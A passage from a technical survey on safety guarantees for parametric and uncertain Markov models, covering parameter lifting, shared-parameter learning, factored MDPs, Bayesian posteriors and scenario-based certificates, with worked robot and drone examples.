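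The researchers then tested whether using derivatives to choose what to sample reduces the data needed. They used a grid world with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters. Starting from 100 samples of each parameter, a program repeatedly chose one parameter to sample further. Choosing the parameter with the largest derivative brought the upper bound towards the true value faster than sampling uniformly or choosing the one with the widest interval. It also worked better than a rule based on expected visits times interval width, which leaves out how much the next states differ in value. The test assumed that the program could sample any parameter it chose. Each interval had its own 90% confidence level, with no correction for the number of parameters or for repeated looks at the data, so the upper bounds are not valid 90% guarantees.

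Terrain 3 has a derivative of 0 because the vehicle's route never crosses it. The zero is correct for a fixed route, but it can mislead a designer who is still choosing a policy. Badings and colleagues leave that case to future work. With the Hoeffding margins, the delivery robot's robust policy never uses the slow gear, so one more test step in that gear would not change the guarantee. But if the slow gear's observed frequencies stayed the same, its worst-case risk would fall below the normal gear's after roughly 2,750 recorded steps, and the policy would switch.

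## Models whose transition probabilities share unknown parameters

A few unknown quantities, such as a sensor's error rate or the wind, often determine many of a model's transition probabilities. In a parametric Markov chain or parametric MDP, each transition probability is a function of unknown parameters, usually a polynomial such as $x$, $1-x$ or $0.3x+0.7y$. Choosing a value for every parameter turns the model into an ordinary chain or MDP. The earlier system that fails with probability $x(1-x)$, with $x$ between 0.1 and 0.9, is a parametric Markov chain with one parameter. Its true worst-case risk is 0.25, but interval methods, which let $x$ differ between the two states, give 0.81.

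### Every value, some value, or which values

Suppose this system is required to fail with probability at most 0.2. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) distinguishes several problems about a region, meaning a set of parameter values. Region verification means checking whether every value in the region meets the requirement. Not every value does here, because $x=0.5$ gives a risk of 0.25. Feasibility means checking whether at least one value meets it, and $x=0.1$ does, with a risk of 0.09. Partitioning means finding which values meet it, which here are those up to about 0.276 and from about 0.724 upwards. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the partitioning problem, so that a program covers, say, 95% of the region with rectangles that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe and leaves the rest undecided.

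A safety guarantee about an unknown quantity requires region verification. Feasibility is useful when designers can set the parameter, such as the probability that a network device waits before transmitting.

In a parametric MDP, the answer also depends on whether the policy may differ from one parameter value to another. Suppose a robot must choose between two routes, each with two exposed crossings. At every crossing a gust comes from the east with probability $x$ and otherwise from the west, with $x$ again between 0.1 and 0.9. On the first route the robot crashes if both gusts come from the east, and on the second if both come from the west. The risks are $x^2$ and $(1-x)^2$, so

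$$\max_x\min_\pi r(\pi,x)=0.25,\qquad \min_\pi\max_x r(\pi,x)=0.41 .$$

The first figure is for a robot that knows $x$ before it sets out and takes the better route. A robot that doesn't know $x$ does best by choosing its route with a fair coin toss, and its risk is 0.41 at either end of the range. "For every $x$ there is a safe policy" is therefore weaker than "there is a policy that is safe for every $x$", and a robot that doesn't know $x$ needs the stronger guarantee. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each parameter value under its own optimal policy, so its method would report the 0.25. The order of the quantifiers makes no difference if an unknown environment chooses the actions, because the requirement must then hold for all policies and all values of $x$.

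### The risk as a formula

The oldest approach computes the risk as a formula in the parameters. State elimination removes the states of a parametric Markov chain one at a time and adjusts the remaining transitions so that the risk stays the same. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability $x$ and otherwise to a safe stop. State 2 leads back to state 1 with probability $y$ and otherwise to the target, which we take to be unsafe. Removing state 2 gives state 1 a direct transition to the target with probability $x(1-y)$ and a loop to itself with probability $xy$. A run can go around the loop any number of times, so removing the loop gives

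$$r(x,y)=x(1-y)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(xy)^k=\frac{x(1-y)}{1-xy}.$$

The result is a rational function, a ratio of two polynomials. To verify a region of parameter values, a program passes the inequality $r(x,y)>p$ to a solver for polynomial inequalities. If the solver proves that no point in the region satisfies the inequality, every value in the region is safe.

State elimination can work on models with millions of states, but not on models with many parameters. If a run survives ten stages with probabilities $1-x_1,\dots,1-x_{10}$, the product of these probabilities has 1,024 terms when multiplied out. In general, the formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) found in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* that the formula was often too large for the solver even when a program could compute it. In parametric MDPs, different policies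 may also be optimal for different parameter values. For the robot with two routes, the lowest risk is $x^2$ up to $x=0.5$ and $(1-x)^2$ above it. In a larger model, a program would have to find many such pieces and the boundaries between them.

The problem is hard for any method. Jansen and colleagues explain that feasibility is complete for the existential theory of the reals, which means that it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root. This class contains NP and lies within PSPACE. To see the connection, take the inequality $y-2x^2y\ge\tfrac12$ for $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, a variant of an example in their survey. Repeatedly replacing $-x$ by $(1-x)-1$, and likewise for $y$, removes the negative coefficients. Dividing by 8 then gives

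$$\tfrac28(1-x)xy+\tfrac28(1-x)y+\tfrac28(1-y)+\tfrac18y\;\ge\;\tfrac5{16}.$$

The left side is the probability that a Markov chain reaches its target. The first step selects one of the four products with probability equal to its coefficient, or stops with the remaining probability of 1/8. To reach the target, the run must then take one transition for each factor of the selected product. A method that solves feasibility problems can therefore solve polynomial inequalities, even if it only accepts chains without loops whose parametric transitions are all of the form $x$ or $1-x$. Region verification is just as hard, since a region is safe exactly when no value in it is unsafe. For a fixed number of parameters, feasibility in Markov chains takes polynomial time. Whether the same holds for MDPs was still open in 2022.

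### Parameter lifting

Quatmann and colleagues avoid the formula by returning to the calculation that ignores sharing and repeating it on smaller and smaller regions. Their method, parameter lifting, has four steps:

1. Give each state its own copy of every parameter, which drops the sharing between states.
2. In each state, let nature choose the lowest or highest value of each copy. This is enough because the transition probabilities are linear in each parameter separately, so the worst value is at one end of its range.
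3. Solve the resulting model. A parametric Markov chain becomes an MDP in which nature chooses the actions, and a parametric MDP becomes a game between the designer and nature.
4. Accept the region if the worst case meets the requirement, and reject it if the best case violates it. Otherwise, split the region and repeat the steps for each part.

For the two-state example, splitting the range from 0.1 to 0.9 into equal parts gives these results:

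| Number of parts | Highest calculated risk in any part |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.275 |

Nature can still use the upper end of a part in the first state and the lower end in the second, but the two ends get closer together as the parts shrink. A part of width $w$ next to $x=0.5$ has a calculated risk of $0.5(0.5+w)$, which exceeds 0.25 by $0.5w$, so each further split halves the excess.

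If the risk must be at most 0.3, the program can stop splitting some parts earlier than others. Of the four parts, the outer two have a calculated risk of 0.27 and need no further work. Only the inner two need another split, so the program solves 11 models in total. If the limit is 0.2, checking $x=0.5$ alone shows that the region is not safe. If the limit is exactly 0.25, the program never finishes, because the parts next to 0.5 always have a calculated risk slightly above the limit.

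When a region of a parametric MDP is split, lifting can accept each part using a different policy. For the robot with two routes and a risk limit of 0.25, lifting accepts the range from 0.1 to 0.5 using the first route and the range from 0.5 to 0.9 using the second. This shows that every value of $x$ has a safe policy, but no single policy guarantees a risk below 0.41 across both ranges. If $x$ is unknown when the robot runs, engineers have to fix one policy and verify it on all the parts to get a guarantee.

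According to Quatmann and colleagues, earlier programs could handle a couple of thousand states and a few parameters. Lifting worked on models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions. Having many parameters is still a problem, though, because halving the range of each of 20 parameters splits the parameter space into more than a million parts.

### Fewer splits

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of splits by merging transitions first. If several steps in a row depend on the same parameter, its big-step transformation replaces them with one step whose probability is a polynomial in that parameter. In the two-state example, this gives a single transition with probability $x(1-x)$, which ranges from 0.09 to 0.25, so the first calculation is already exact. In the paper's own example, the risk is $p(1-p)q$, with $p$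 between 0.3 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.6 and 0.7, and it must stay below 20%. Without merging, the first calculation gives an upper bound of 29.4%, and the program needs at least six models to prove the requirement. With merging, one model gives the true maximum of 17.5%.

The probabilities of merged transitions are no longer linear in each parameter, so the worst value need not be at an end of the parameter's range. Heck and colleagues therefore compute an interval for each transition and solve an interval Markov chain instead of an MDP. They can also verify regions in which some transition probabilities reach zero, which the original method excluded. Intervals also help when many parameters affect the same state. In one test model, the original method listed every combination of extreme values. It took 126 seconds for a state with 23 possible next states and ran out of memory at 24, while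 the interval version handled up to 32 in less than a second. On models that suit both methods, the interval version without merging took 1.46 times as long as the original on average.

To test merging, Heck and colleagues used gradient descent to find a parameter value with nearly the worst result, then had the program prove that no value in the region was worse by more than a small margin. On one benchmark with 100 parameters, the proof took two seconds and needed only one region. Without merging, the program failed to finish within the one-hour limit on a version with only five parameters. Merging never increased the number of regions, but on some circuit models, computing the large polynomials took more time than was saved by avoiding splits.

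*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends lifting to continuous-time models with a deadline. The method first divides time into small steps, then adds auxiliary parameters where they are needed to keep the highest and lowest risks at the corners of the region. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) gives the first verification and synthesis algorithms for parametric MDPs with general, possibly continuous, state and action spaces.

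### Searching for one good or bad value

Finding one suitable parameter value is often much easier in practice than verifying a whole region, because a program can guess a value and check it with an ordinary model checker. Guessing well is difficult because the equations for the risk multiply unknown parameters by unknown risks, which makes the problem non-convex. Convex-optimization methods replace these products with approximations around the current guess, solve the easier problem to get a better guess, and repeat. Jansen and colleagues report that combining these methods with model checking improves them, and that such advances have made it possible to handle models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

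Gradient descent follows the derivative of the risk instead. Computing this derivative exactly requires solving a system of equations over all the states. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, estimate it from simulated runs. Each run contributes its outcome, which is 1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, multiplied by the derivative of the logarithm of the run's probability. In the two-state example, a failing run has probability $x(1-x)$, so the average contribution is

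$$x(1-x)\left(\frac1x-\frac1{1-x}\right)=1-2x ,$$

which is the derivative of the risk. The estimate is correct on average if runs end with probability 1 and the model meets some regularity conditions, and the program never has to store the whole model. For rare failures, however, almost every run contributes 0, so the estimate needs very many runs.

These searches can find dangerous parameter values but can't prove that none exist. The method of Chi and colleagues has a similar limitation. It fits a polynomial to the risks at sampled parameter values and guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the polynomial's error stays within a calculated margin for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the values. That fraction depends on the sampling distribution and may include the most dangerous values.

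### Learning the shared parameters from data

Sharing parameters also lets data from one part of a model reduce uncertainty in other parts. Suppose a robot drives through 50 cells of a corridor, and the engineers have recorded 20 steps in each without a crash. If they estimate each cell separately and divide an error probability of 5% among the cells, the upper limit on each crash probability is 29%, and the worst-case risk for the whole corridor is almost 100%. If all the cells are known to have the same crash probability, the engineers can pool the 1,000 steps. The upper limit then falls to 0.3% per step, and the worst-case risk for the corridor falls to 14%.

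Pooling of this kind, or parameter tying, requires transitions with exactly the same formula. Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to transitions whose formulas differ but contain the same parameters. In their example, a controller communicates with a Mars rover through two unreliable satellite channels. The probability of success at each position is $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, with known weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ and unknown channel reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The method pools the counts for identical formulas, then computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each distinct unknown formula, dividing $\delta$ among the intervals. An interval from $l$ to $u$ for a formula $f$ restricts the parameters to values with $l\le f(\theta)\le u$. The values that satisfy all these restrictions form the region $\mathcal U$, which contains the true parameters with probability at least $1-\delta$.

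In the two-state example, suppose the data put both the probability of moving on from the first state and the probability of failing in the second between 0.4 and 0.7. Treating the intervals separately gives a risk bound of $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. But if the first probability is $x$ and the second is $1-x$, the second interval also requires $x$ to be between 0.3 and 0.6, so $x$ must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Each probability is then at most 0.6, and the bound falls to 0.36. This is still above the true maximum of 0.25 because the calculation allows different values of $x$ in the two states. Schnitzer and colleagues accept this looser bound to keep the calculation tractable.

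They tested three ways to turn $\mathcal U$ into a rectangular uncertainty set:

- **By state-action pair:** nature picks any point of $\mathcal U$ separately for each pair. The bounds are the tightest of the three, but in general the program solves a linear program for every pair in every round of value iteration.
- **By formula:** the program computes the range of each distinct formula over $\mathcal U$ once, with two linear programs per formula, and then solves an ordinary interval MDP.
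- **By parameter:** the program encloses $\mathcal U$ in a box with one range per parameter. This takes only two linear programs per parameter, but the bounds can be looser than those from the original intervals.

The tests used 100,000 simulated runs per model and a confidence level of 99.9%. For each method, Schnitzer and colleagues computed a lower and an upper bound on the value of the true model's optimal policy. The table gives the results for the largest version of each of five models. The values are probabilities for the first two models and expected totals for the other three.

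| Model | States | Pooled intervals only | Ranges by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.63 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.88 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Engagement | 19,994 | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |
| Glider | 4,757 | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 |

The comparison column already includes pooling, so the improvement comes entirely from combining different formulas. Combining them adds little time on the largest models. For example, the rover took 2,306 seconds instead of 2,169. The method by state-action pair narrowed the aircraft bounds slightly further, to between 0.77 and 0.84, but it took five times as long as the method by formula and exceeded the two-hour limit on the rover. The method by formula failed on a model with 185,209 distinct formulas, where only the box gave a better result than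 pooling alone.

In a second experiment, the program used its current model to decide which actions to try next. Learning with shared parameters needed up to ten times fewer runs to certify the same performance. The guarantee is less secure here because sampling that depends on earlier results needs the wider intervals that Kueffner and colleagues call for.

### Systems made of separate components

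Engineers may also know that different parts of a system change independently. In a factored MDP, a state is a list of components. Given the current state and action, each component takes its next value independently, with probabilities that usually depend on only a few of the others. A network of ten machines, each working or down, has 1,024 possible next states, but in each state only ten failure probabilities determine the distribution over the next state. Every observed step also provides data about all ten machines.

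*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) builds a confidence set for each component of the model and allows any combination of distributions from these sets. The probability of a joint outcome is the product of the component probabilities. The set of these products is not convex, but the worst case always combines corners of the component sets, so a program can find it by trying every combination of corners, although there may be far too many to try.

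Multiplying the interval bounds is much faster but can be very loose. Suppose one component fails with probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability that both fail is then at most $0.6\times0.3=0.18$, and the probability that only the second fails is at most $0.8\times0.3=0.24$. An analysis that allows both maxima at once gives the second component a failure probability of 0.42, although $q$ is at most 0.3. The two maxima cannot occur together, because the first requires $p=0.6$ and the second requires $p=0.2$.

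McCormick envelopes rule out most such combinations with linear inequalities. For example, since $p\ge0.2$ and $q\ge0.1$, the product $(p-0.2)(q-0.1)$ can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives $h\ge0.1p+0.2q-0.02$, where $h$ stands for $pq$. There are three similar inequalities for the other combinations of bounds, and together they restore the limit of 0.3 in this example. (The method for shared parameters uses the same inequalities when a formula multiplies parameters together.)

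On all seven benchmarks in the main comparison, McCormick envelopes gave the same values as trying all the corners, to the precision shown, while multiplied intervals were off by 8% to 36%. For an aircraft model with 11,153 states and 1.26 million transitions, the envelopes took 44 seconds and the corners took 2,536 seconds. To reach the same guarantee on an aircraft model, learning without the component structure needed a million simulated runs, while learning with it needed 100,000 using multiplied intervals and 60,000 using McCormick envelopes.

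### When the assumed structure is wrong

All these improvements depend on assumptions about the system that the confidence level does not cover. In the two-state example with intervals from 0.4 to 0.7, suppose the two probabilities are unrelated and both equal 0.65. Both intervals are correct, and the region for $x$, from 0.4 to 0.6, looks normal. But the true risk is $0.65^2 \approx 0.42$, above the calculated bound of 0.36. The bound of 0.49 from separate intervals is still valid.

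More data can reveal the error. If both intervals shrink to between 0.6 and 0.7, $x$ must be at least 0.6 to satisfy the first and at most 0.4 to satisfy the second, so no value of $x$ satisfies both. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that if the assumed formulas are correct, the region $\mathcal U$ is empty with probability at most $\delta$. An empty region is therefore evidence against the formulas, and they recommend using the intervals instead. A nonempty region doesn't confirm the formulas, as the example shows.

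The intervals used as a fallback should also come from separate counts, because pooling assumes that the cells share one crash probability. If one of the 50 corridor cells is a slippery ramp with a crash probability of 5% per step, the robot has a 36% chance of completing its 20 test steps there without a crash. If that happens, pooling gives the ramp the same 0.3% limit as every other cell. The calculated risk of a crash in ten crossings of the ramp is then at most 3%, while the true risk is 40%. Checking whether $\mathcal U$ is empty can't detect this error, because the program merges the counts before it compares any intervals.

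A learning method that counts each component's failures separately cannot detect a false assumption that the failures are independent, however much data it has. Suppose two backup systems each fail with probability 0.01, always because of the same power cut. A factored model estimates both failure probabilities correctly but multiplies them, which gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail, when the true probability is 0.01.

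## Bayesian posteriors and samples of whole environments

An uncertainty set contains the transition probabilities that remain possible but doesn't rank them by likelihood, so its worst case can depend on a combination that is very unlikely given the data. Bayesian methods instead put a probability distribution on the unknown transition probabilities. They start with a prior distribution, which describes what the engineers believe before testing, and use Bayes' rule to combine it with the data to get a posterior distribution.

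### From counts to a distribution over the risk

The usual prior for the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ of $K$ possible next states is a Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_i$ per next state, and its density is proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\alpha_i-1}$. If tests produce counts $k_1,\dots,k_K$, their likelihood is proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{k_i}$, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\alpha_i+k_i$. Setting every $\alpha_i$ to 1 makes the prior uniform.

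With a uniform prior, the delivery robot's 10 crashes, 190 finishes and 800 continuations give a posterior with parameters 11, 191 and 801. The risk per trip is the crash probability divided by the sum of the crash and finish probabilities. It follows the distribution Beta(11, 191), a Dirichlet distribution with two outcomes. The mean is 5.4%, and 95% of the probability lies below 8.3%. The distribution also gives the probability that the robot meets a given requirement, which is 42% for "at most 5%" and 99% for "at most 10%". Larger models rarely have such a formula, so a program draws many transition functions from the posterior, calculates the risk under each, and finds the value that 95% of these risks stay below.

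The limit of 8.3% is lower than the earlier ones, but this has little to do with the prior. Counting whole trips instead of transitions already lowered the limit to 9.0% with a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, and the one-sided limit is also 8.3%. (It is the 95% point of Beta(11, 190), so the two methods differ by one imaginary finished trip.)

| Method, at 95% | Upper limit on risk per trip |
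|---|---|
| Hoeffding interval for each transition | 29.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition | about 11% |
| One-sided Hoeffding limit for trips | 13.7% |
| One-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for trips | 8.3% |
| Posterior of the risk | 8.3% |

Most of the gap between 8.3% and either of the first two limits therefore comes from bounding the transitions separately. The posterior avoids this because it assigns a probability to each combination of errors.

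### What the two guarantees mean

The two limits of 8.3% have different meanings. Whatever the true risk is, at least 95% of repeated tests would produce a frequentist limit above it. The Bayesian limit means that, given this test's data and the prior, this robot's risk is below 8.3% with probability 95%. As Petrik and Russell (2019) explain in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, the frequentist statement treats the dataset as random and the true model as fixed, while the Bayesian statement treats the model as random and the dataset as fixed.

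A company can't use frequentist coverage alone to work out how many of the designs that pass are unsafe, because coverage doesn't account for how common unsafe designs are. The prior supplies that information. If the company's designs really vary as the prior describes, at least 95% of those that reach a 95% posterior probability of being safe are safe. This holds even if engineers test each design until it reaches that level, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. However, this guarantee does not protect against passing a particular bad design. If a design's risk is exactly at the limit, a team that never stops testing it will eventually see the posterior probability reach 95%.

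### When the data contain no crash

The choice of prior matters most for events that have never occurred. If a test of 1,000 steps contains no crashes, the frequentist upper limit on the crash probability per step is 0.30%, while the Bayesian limit depends on the prior.

| Prior for crash probability | Mean of prior | 95% upper limit after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 0.30% |
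| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.19% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 0.0003% |

The third prior has a reasonable-looking mean, but it puts 87% of its probability on crash probabilities below one in a million. If the true crash probability is 0.1%, a test of this length has a 37% chance of containing no crashes, and the limit of 0.0003% would then be too low. Even the second prior, a standard choice, can fall short of 95% coverage. When the true crash probability is 0.2%, its limit is too low in 14% of tests.

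A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it depends on how the engineers define the states. If they split the single crash state into 50 states for different kinds of crash, a uniform Dirichlet prior gives crashes a total probability of 96% before the test. After 1,000 steps without a crash, the posterior mean is still 4.8%, compared with 0.1% for a single crash state.

The prior can even determine the answer completely. The machine that runs forever, for example, has completed a million steps without a crash. Any Dirichlet prior that includes a crash transition gives zero probability to a crash being impossible, so the posterior probability of an eventual crash is 1. If the engineers instead give a 50% prior probability to a crash being impossible, and otherwise use a uniform prior on the crash probability per step, the posterior probability of an eventual crash is about one in a million.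 If they replace the uniform prior with a fixed crash probability of one in a billion per step, the posterior probability of an eventual crash is still almost 50%.

A prior based on earlier data can also be too strong. According to *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026), the estimate is an average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency, weighted by the prior's strength (measured in samples) and the actual sample size. Suppose an older robot crashed on 0.1% of steps, and the engineers give this figure the strength of 10,000 samples. Ten crashes in 1,000 steps of the new robot raise the estimate only to 0.18%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.25%. If the new robot's true crash rate were 0.1%, the probability of ten or more crashes would be about one in ten million, so the engineers should doubt the prior and the posterior computed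 from it.

### The probability of meeting a requirement

*Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017) combines a posterior with the region methods for shared parameters. PRISM first finds the feasible set, the set of all parameter values that meet the requirement. The method then pools the counts for each parameter to update its posterior, and reports the posterior probability of the feasible set as the confidence that the system meets the requirement.

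In the system that fails with probability $x(1-x)$, the risk is at most 0.2 when $x$ is at most 0.276 or at least 0.724. Suppose 20 recorded steps depended on $x$, and the outcome that has probability $x$ occurred in 16 of them. With a uniform prior on $[0, 1]$, the posterior is Beta(17, 5), which gives 73% confidence that the risk is within the limit. The same proportion in 200 steps would raise the confidence to 99%.

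If a transition probability is a weighted sum of several parameters, the data don't identify which parameter produced each transition, so the method treats the missing counts as random, draws them many times, and combines the resulting posteriors.

Polgreen and colleagues also choose which actions to try during testing. For each memoryless policy, they predict how far the next batch of data would move the confidence from 50% towards 0 or 100%, then run the policy with the largest predicted change. In a small model with a feasible range from 0.369 to 0.75, this gave more accurate results than choosing policies or actions at random, except near the edge of the range. If the true value is exactly 0.369, about half of the posterior lies on each side of the edge, however much data there is. When the true value was 0.4, the result was more sensitive to chance with traces of ten steps than with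 traces of two, because longer traces narrow the posterior, and a slight shift in the estimate can then move almost all of it across the edge.

### Choosing a policy with a posterior

To choose a policy, a designer can minimize a high percentile of its posterior risk:

$$\min_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr\big(r(\pi,P)\le y\mid\text{data}\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this percentile criterion for rewards. For the robot's slow gear, 1,000 steps with no crashes and 100 finishes give the posterior Beta(1, 101) for the risk per trip. Its 95th percentile is 2.9%, compared with 8.3% for the normal gear, so the criterion selects the slow gear. This limit needs no correction for comparing policies, because the posterior is conditional on the data that determine the designer's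 choice. If the percentiles are estimated from a limited number of simulated models, though, the selected policy's percentile may be low only because of sampling error, and a fresh set of draws is needed to check it.

Evaluating one policy this way is easy, but finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor therefore optimize an approximation whose error shrinks as the number of observations grows. The approximation is non-convex, but standard global search methods found useful solutions.

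The percentile also does not reflect how bad the remaining cases are. Suppose policy A has a risk of 0.1% with posterior probability 96% and a risk of 100% otherwise, while policy B is certain to have a risk of 2%. The 95% criterion selects A, although its average risk is 4.1%. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the percentile with the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst models. Over the worst 5% of models, A has an average risk of 80%, so this criterion selects B.

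Robust MDPs are another way to approximate the percentile criterion. Petrik and Russell first build a Bayesian version of the $L_1$ ball. For each state-action pair, they center the ball on the posterior mean and choose the smallest radius that captures enough posterior probability. For the robot, a ball with 95% of the posterior probability lets nature move 0.026 of transition probability from finishing to crashing. This gives a risk of 18%, which is worse than the 11% from Clopper–Pearson intervals. The radius has to cover the large uncertainty about finishing and continuing, and nature can then use all of it to make crashing more likely.

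Their second method uses the fact that a ball only has to be harmful enough for the values that the calculation actually produces. Given the data, these values are fixed numbers. For each state-action pair, a program can therefore find the posterior percentile of the expected next value, and the set needs to contain only one distribution at least that harmful. The values depend on the sets and the sets on the values, so the program solves the robust MDP, checks the new values, enlarges the sets where necessary and repeats. Applied to the robot's risk, this condition gives

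$$\Pr\big(p_{\text{crash}}+p_{\text{continue}}\,x\le x\mid\text{data}\big)=0.95 .$$

The inequality inside the brackets holds exactly when the risk per trip is at most $x$, so the bound is again 8.3%. But in models with many state-action pairs, the method still has to divide $\delta$ among them.

Petrik and Russell tested their methods on rewards, where a violation means the true reward falls below the guaranteed one. They simulated 200 datasets of each size for a single action with five next states, at a confidence of 95%. The guarantees from Hoeffding sets and Bayesian balls were never violated, while those from the adapted sets were violated 5% of the time, as intended. On two complete MDPs, the adapted sets gave tighter guarantees than the balls but again had no violations, so they were still too conservative. The repeated solving may never finish, in which case the program can use the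 balls for any pairs that still fail the check.

### Intervals that can widen again

A Dirichlet posterior usually becomes narrower with more data, even if the new data contradict the old. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022) use intervals that can widen after such a conflict. In each round, their method collects data, updates an interval MDP and computes a robust policy. The user can stop it after any round.

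Each transition has an interval and a range of strengths, which express how many samples the interval is worth. After $N$ new samples, $k$ of which took the transition, a bound $b$ with strength $n$ becomes

$$b'=\frac{n\,b+k}{n+N}.$$

The method uses the high end of the strength range if the new frequencies agree with the old bounds, and the low end if they conflict. It checks upper and lower bounds separately. Suppose the robot's crash interval runs from 0.4% to 0.6%, with a strength between 200 and 300. Then it starts to rain, and five of the next 100 steps end in a crash, while the other two frequencies stay within their intervals. The upper bound uses a strength of 200 and rises to 2.07%. The lower bound uses 300 and rises to 1.55%. The new interval is more than twice as wide but still lies well below the observed 5%.

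This widening needs at least three outcomes. With only two, a frequency above one outcome's upper bound usually means the other outcome's frequency is below its lower bound. The published rule then uses the low strength for both bounds, and the interval moves towards the data but still shrinks.

The researchers compared the method with Hoeffding intervals, point estimates and intervals from UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on six small benchmarks. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The new method was the first to find an optimal policy in every benchmark. On a chain of 30 states, it recovered from an early mistake after about 100 runs, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. In another test, they swapped the chain's transition probabilities partway through, which reversed the best action. They capped the strength so that old data could not outweigh new data indefinitely. With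 this cap, only the new method found the optimal policy both before and after the swap, and a lower cap made it adapt faster. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because the intervals' guarantee assumes that the probabilities don't change.

If the probabilities stay fixed, the new intervals converge to the true values, but they have no finite-sample confidence level. The experiments started with intervals from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and strengths from 5 to 10. If a transition has probability 0.5 and 1,000 samples arrive in one batch, the interval shrinks to a width of 0.01. The observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.016, so the interval contains the true probability in only 22% of tests. This percentage falls with more data, because the width shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and the typical error only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. In the experiments, the computed worst cases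 were usually, but not always, lower than the policies' true performance. An engineer can use such a method to find a good policy, but needs a separate test to certify it.

### Environments drawn from an unknown distribution

So far, a distribution over transition functions has described ignorance about one fixed system. It can also describe real variation, such as the different winds a drone flies in from day to day. An uncertain parametric MDP is a parametric MDP with a probability distribution over its parameters. Engineers usually don't know this distribution, but they can sample environments from it, for example by flying the drone on different days, and they want a guarantee for the next environment.

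The scenario approach gives such a guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Suppose the engineers fix a policy, sample $N$ environments independently, and know the policy's probability of success in each. They take the lowest of these probabilities as the guaranteed performance. The guarantee fails in a new environment that is worse than all the sampled ones. If such environments made up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, all $N$ samples would have had to miss the worst fraction $\varepsilon$, which happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this equal to the allowed error probability $\eta$ gives

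$$\varepsilon=1-\eta^{1/N}.$$

For 300 environments and 99% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 1.5%. This follows the same rule as for clean test records, with environments in place of steps. The number of states and parameters doesn't affect $\varepsilon$.

In practice, the engineers don't know the probability of success in a sampled environment either, so Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, learn an interval MDP for each environment from recorded runs. Each interval MDP gives a lower bound on the policy's performance that is valid with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.0001$, all 300 bounds are valid with probability 97%, which is too low for a 99% guarantee. The proof therefore allows a few bounds to be invalid and counts those environments as violations, which raises the risk bound to 2.7%.

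A shorter argument makes this increase unnecessary if the engineers collect the same number of runs in every environment. Write $J$ for the true performance in a random environment and $\underline J$ for the lower bound calculated from its runs. A true performance below some level $t$ then leads to a calculated bound below $t$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$, so

$$\Pr(\underline J<t)\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(J<t).$$

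The scenario approach, applied directly to the calculated bounds, limits the left side to 1.5%. Dividing by 0.9999 barely changes that figure.

The experiments used 600 sampled environments for most of the six benchmarks, half for training the policy and half for the certificate. The two groups must be separate because a policy may do unusually well in environments it has trained on. The program processed up to a million runs per environment. In one benchmark, a drone had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the certificate guaranteed a success probability of 0.71, with 99% confidence that at most 2.7% of environments fall below this. When the policy was tested in 1,000 new environments, its success probability was below 0.71 in 0.3% of them. This is close to the expected average, since a new environment is equally likely to have any rank when added to the 300 used for the certificate,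 and so has a 1/301 chance of being the worst.

Discarding the worst sampled environments raises the guaranteed performance but also the risk of falling short of it. For the drone, the risk bound is 5.2% after discarding five environments, compared with an observed rate of 2.3%, and 7.5% after discarding ten, compared with 5.7%. The engineers have to choose the number of discards before seeing the results, because the theorem doesn't cover a choice made afterward. The implementation also uses the corrected Wilson interval, which has the flaw that Budde and colleagues reported.

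### Certificates from complete runs

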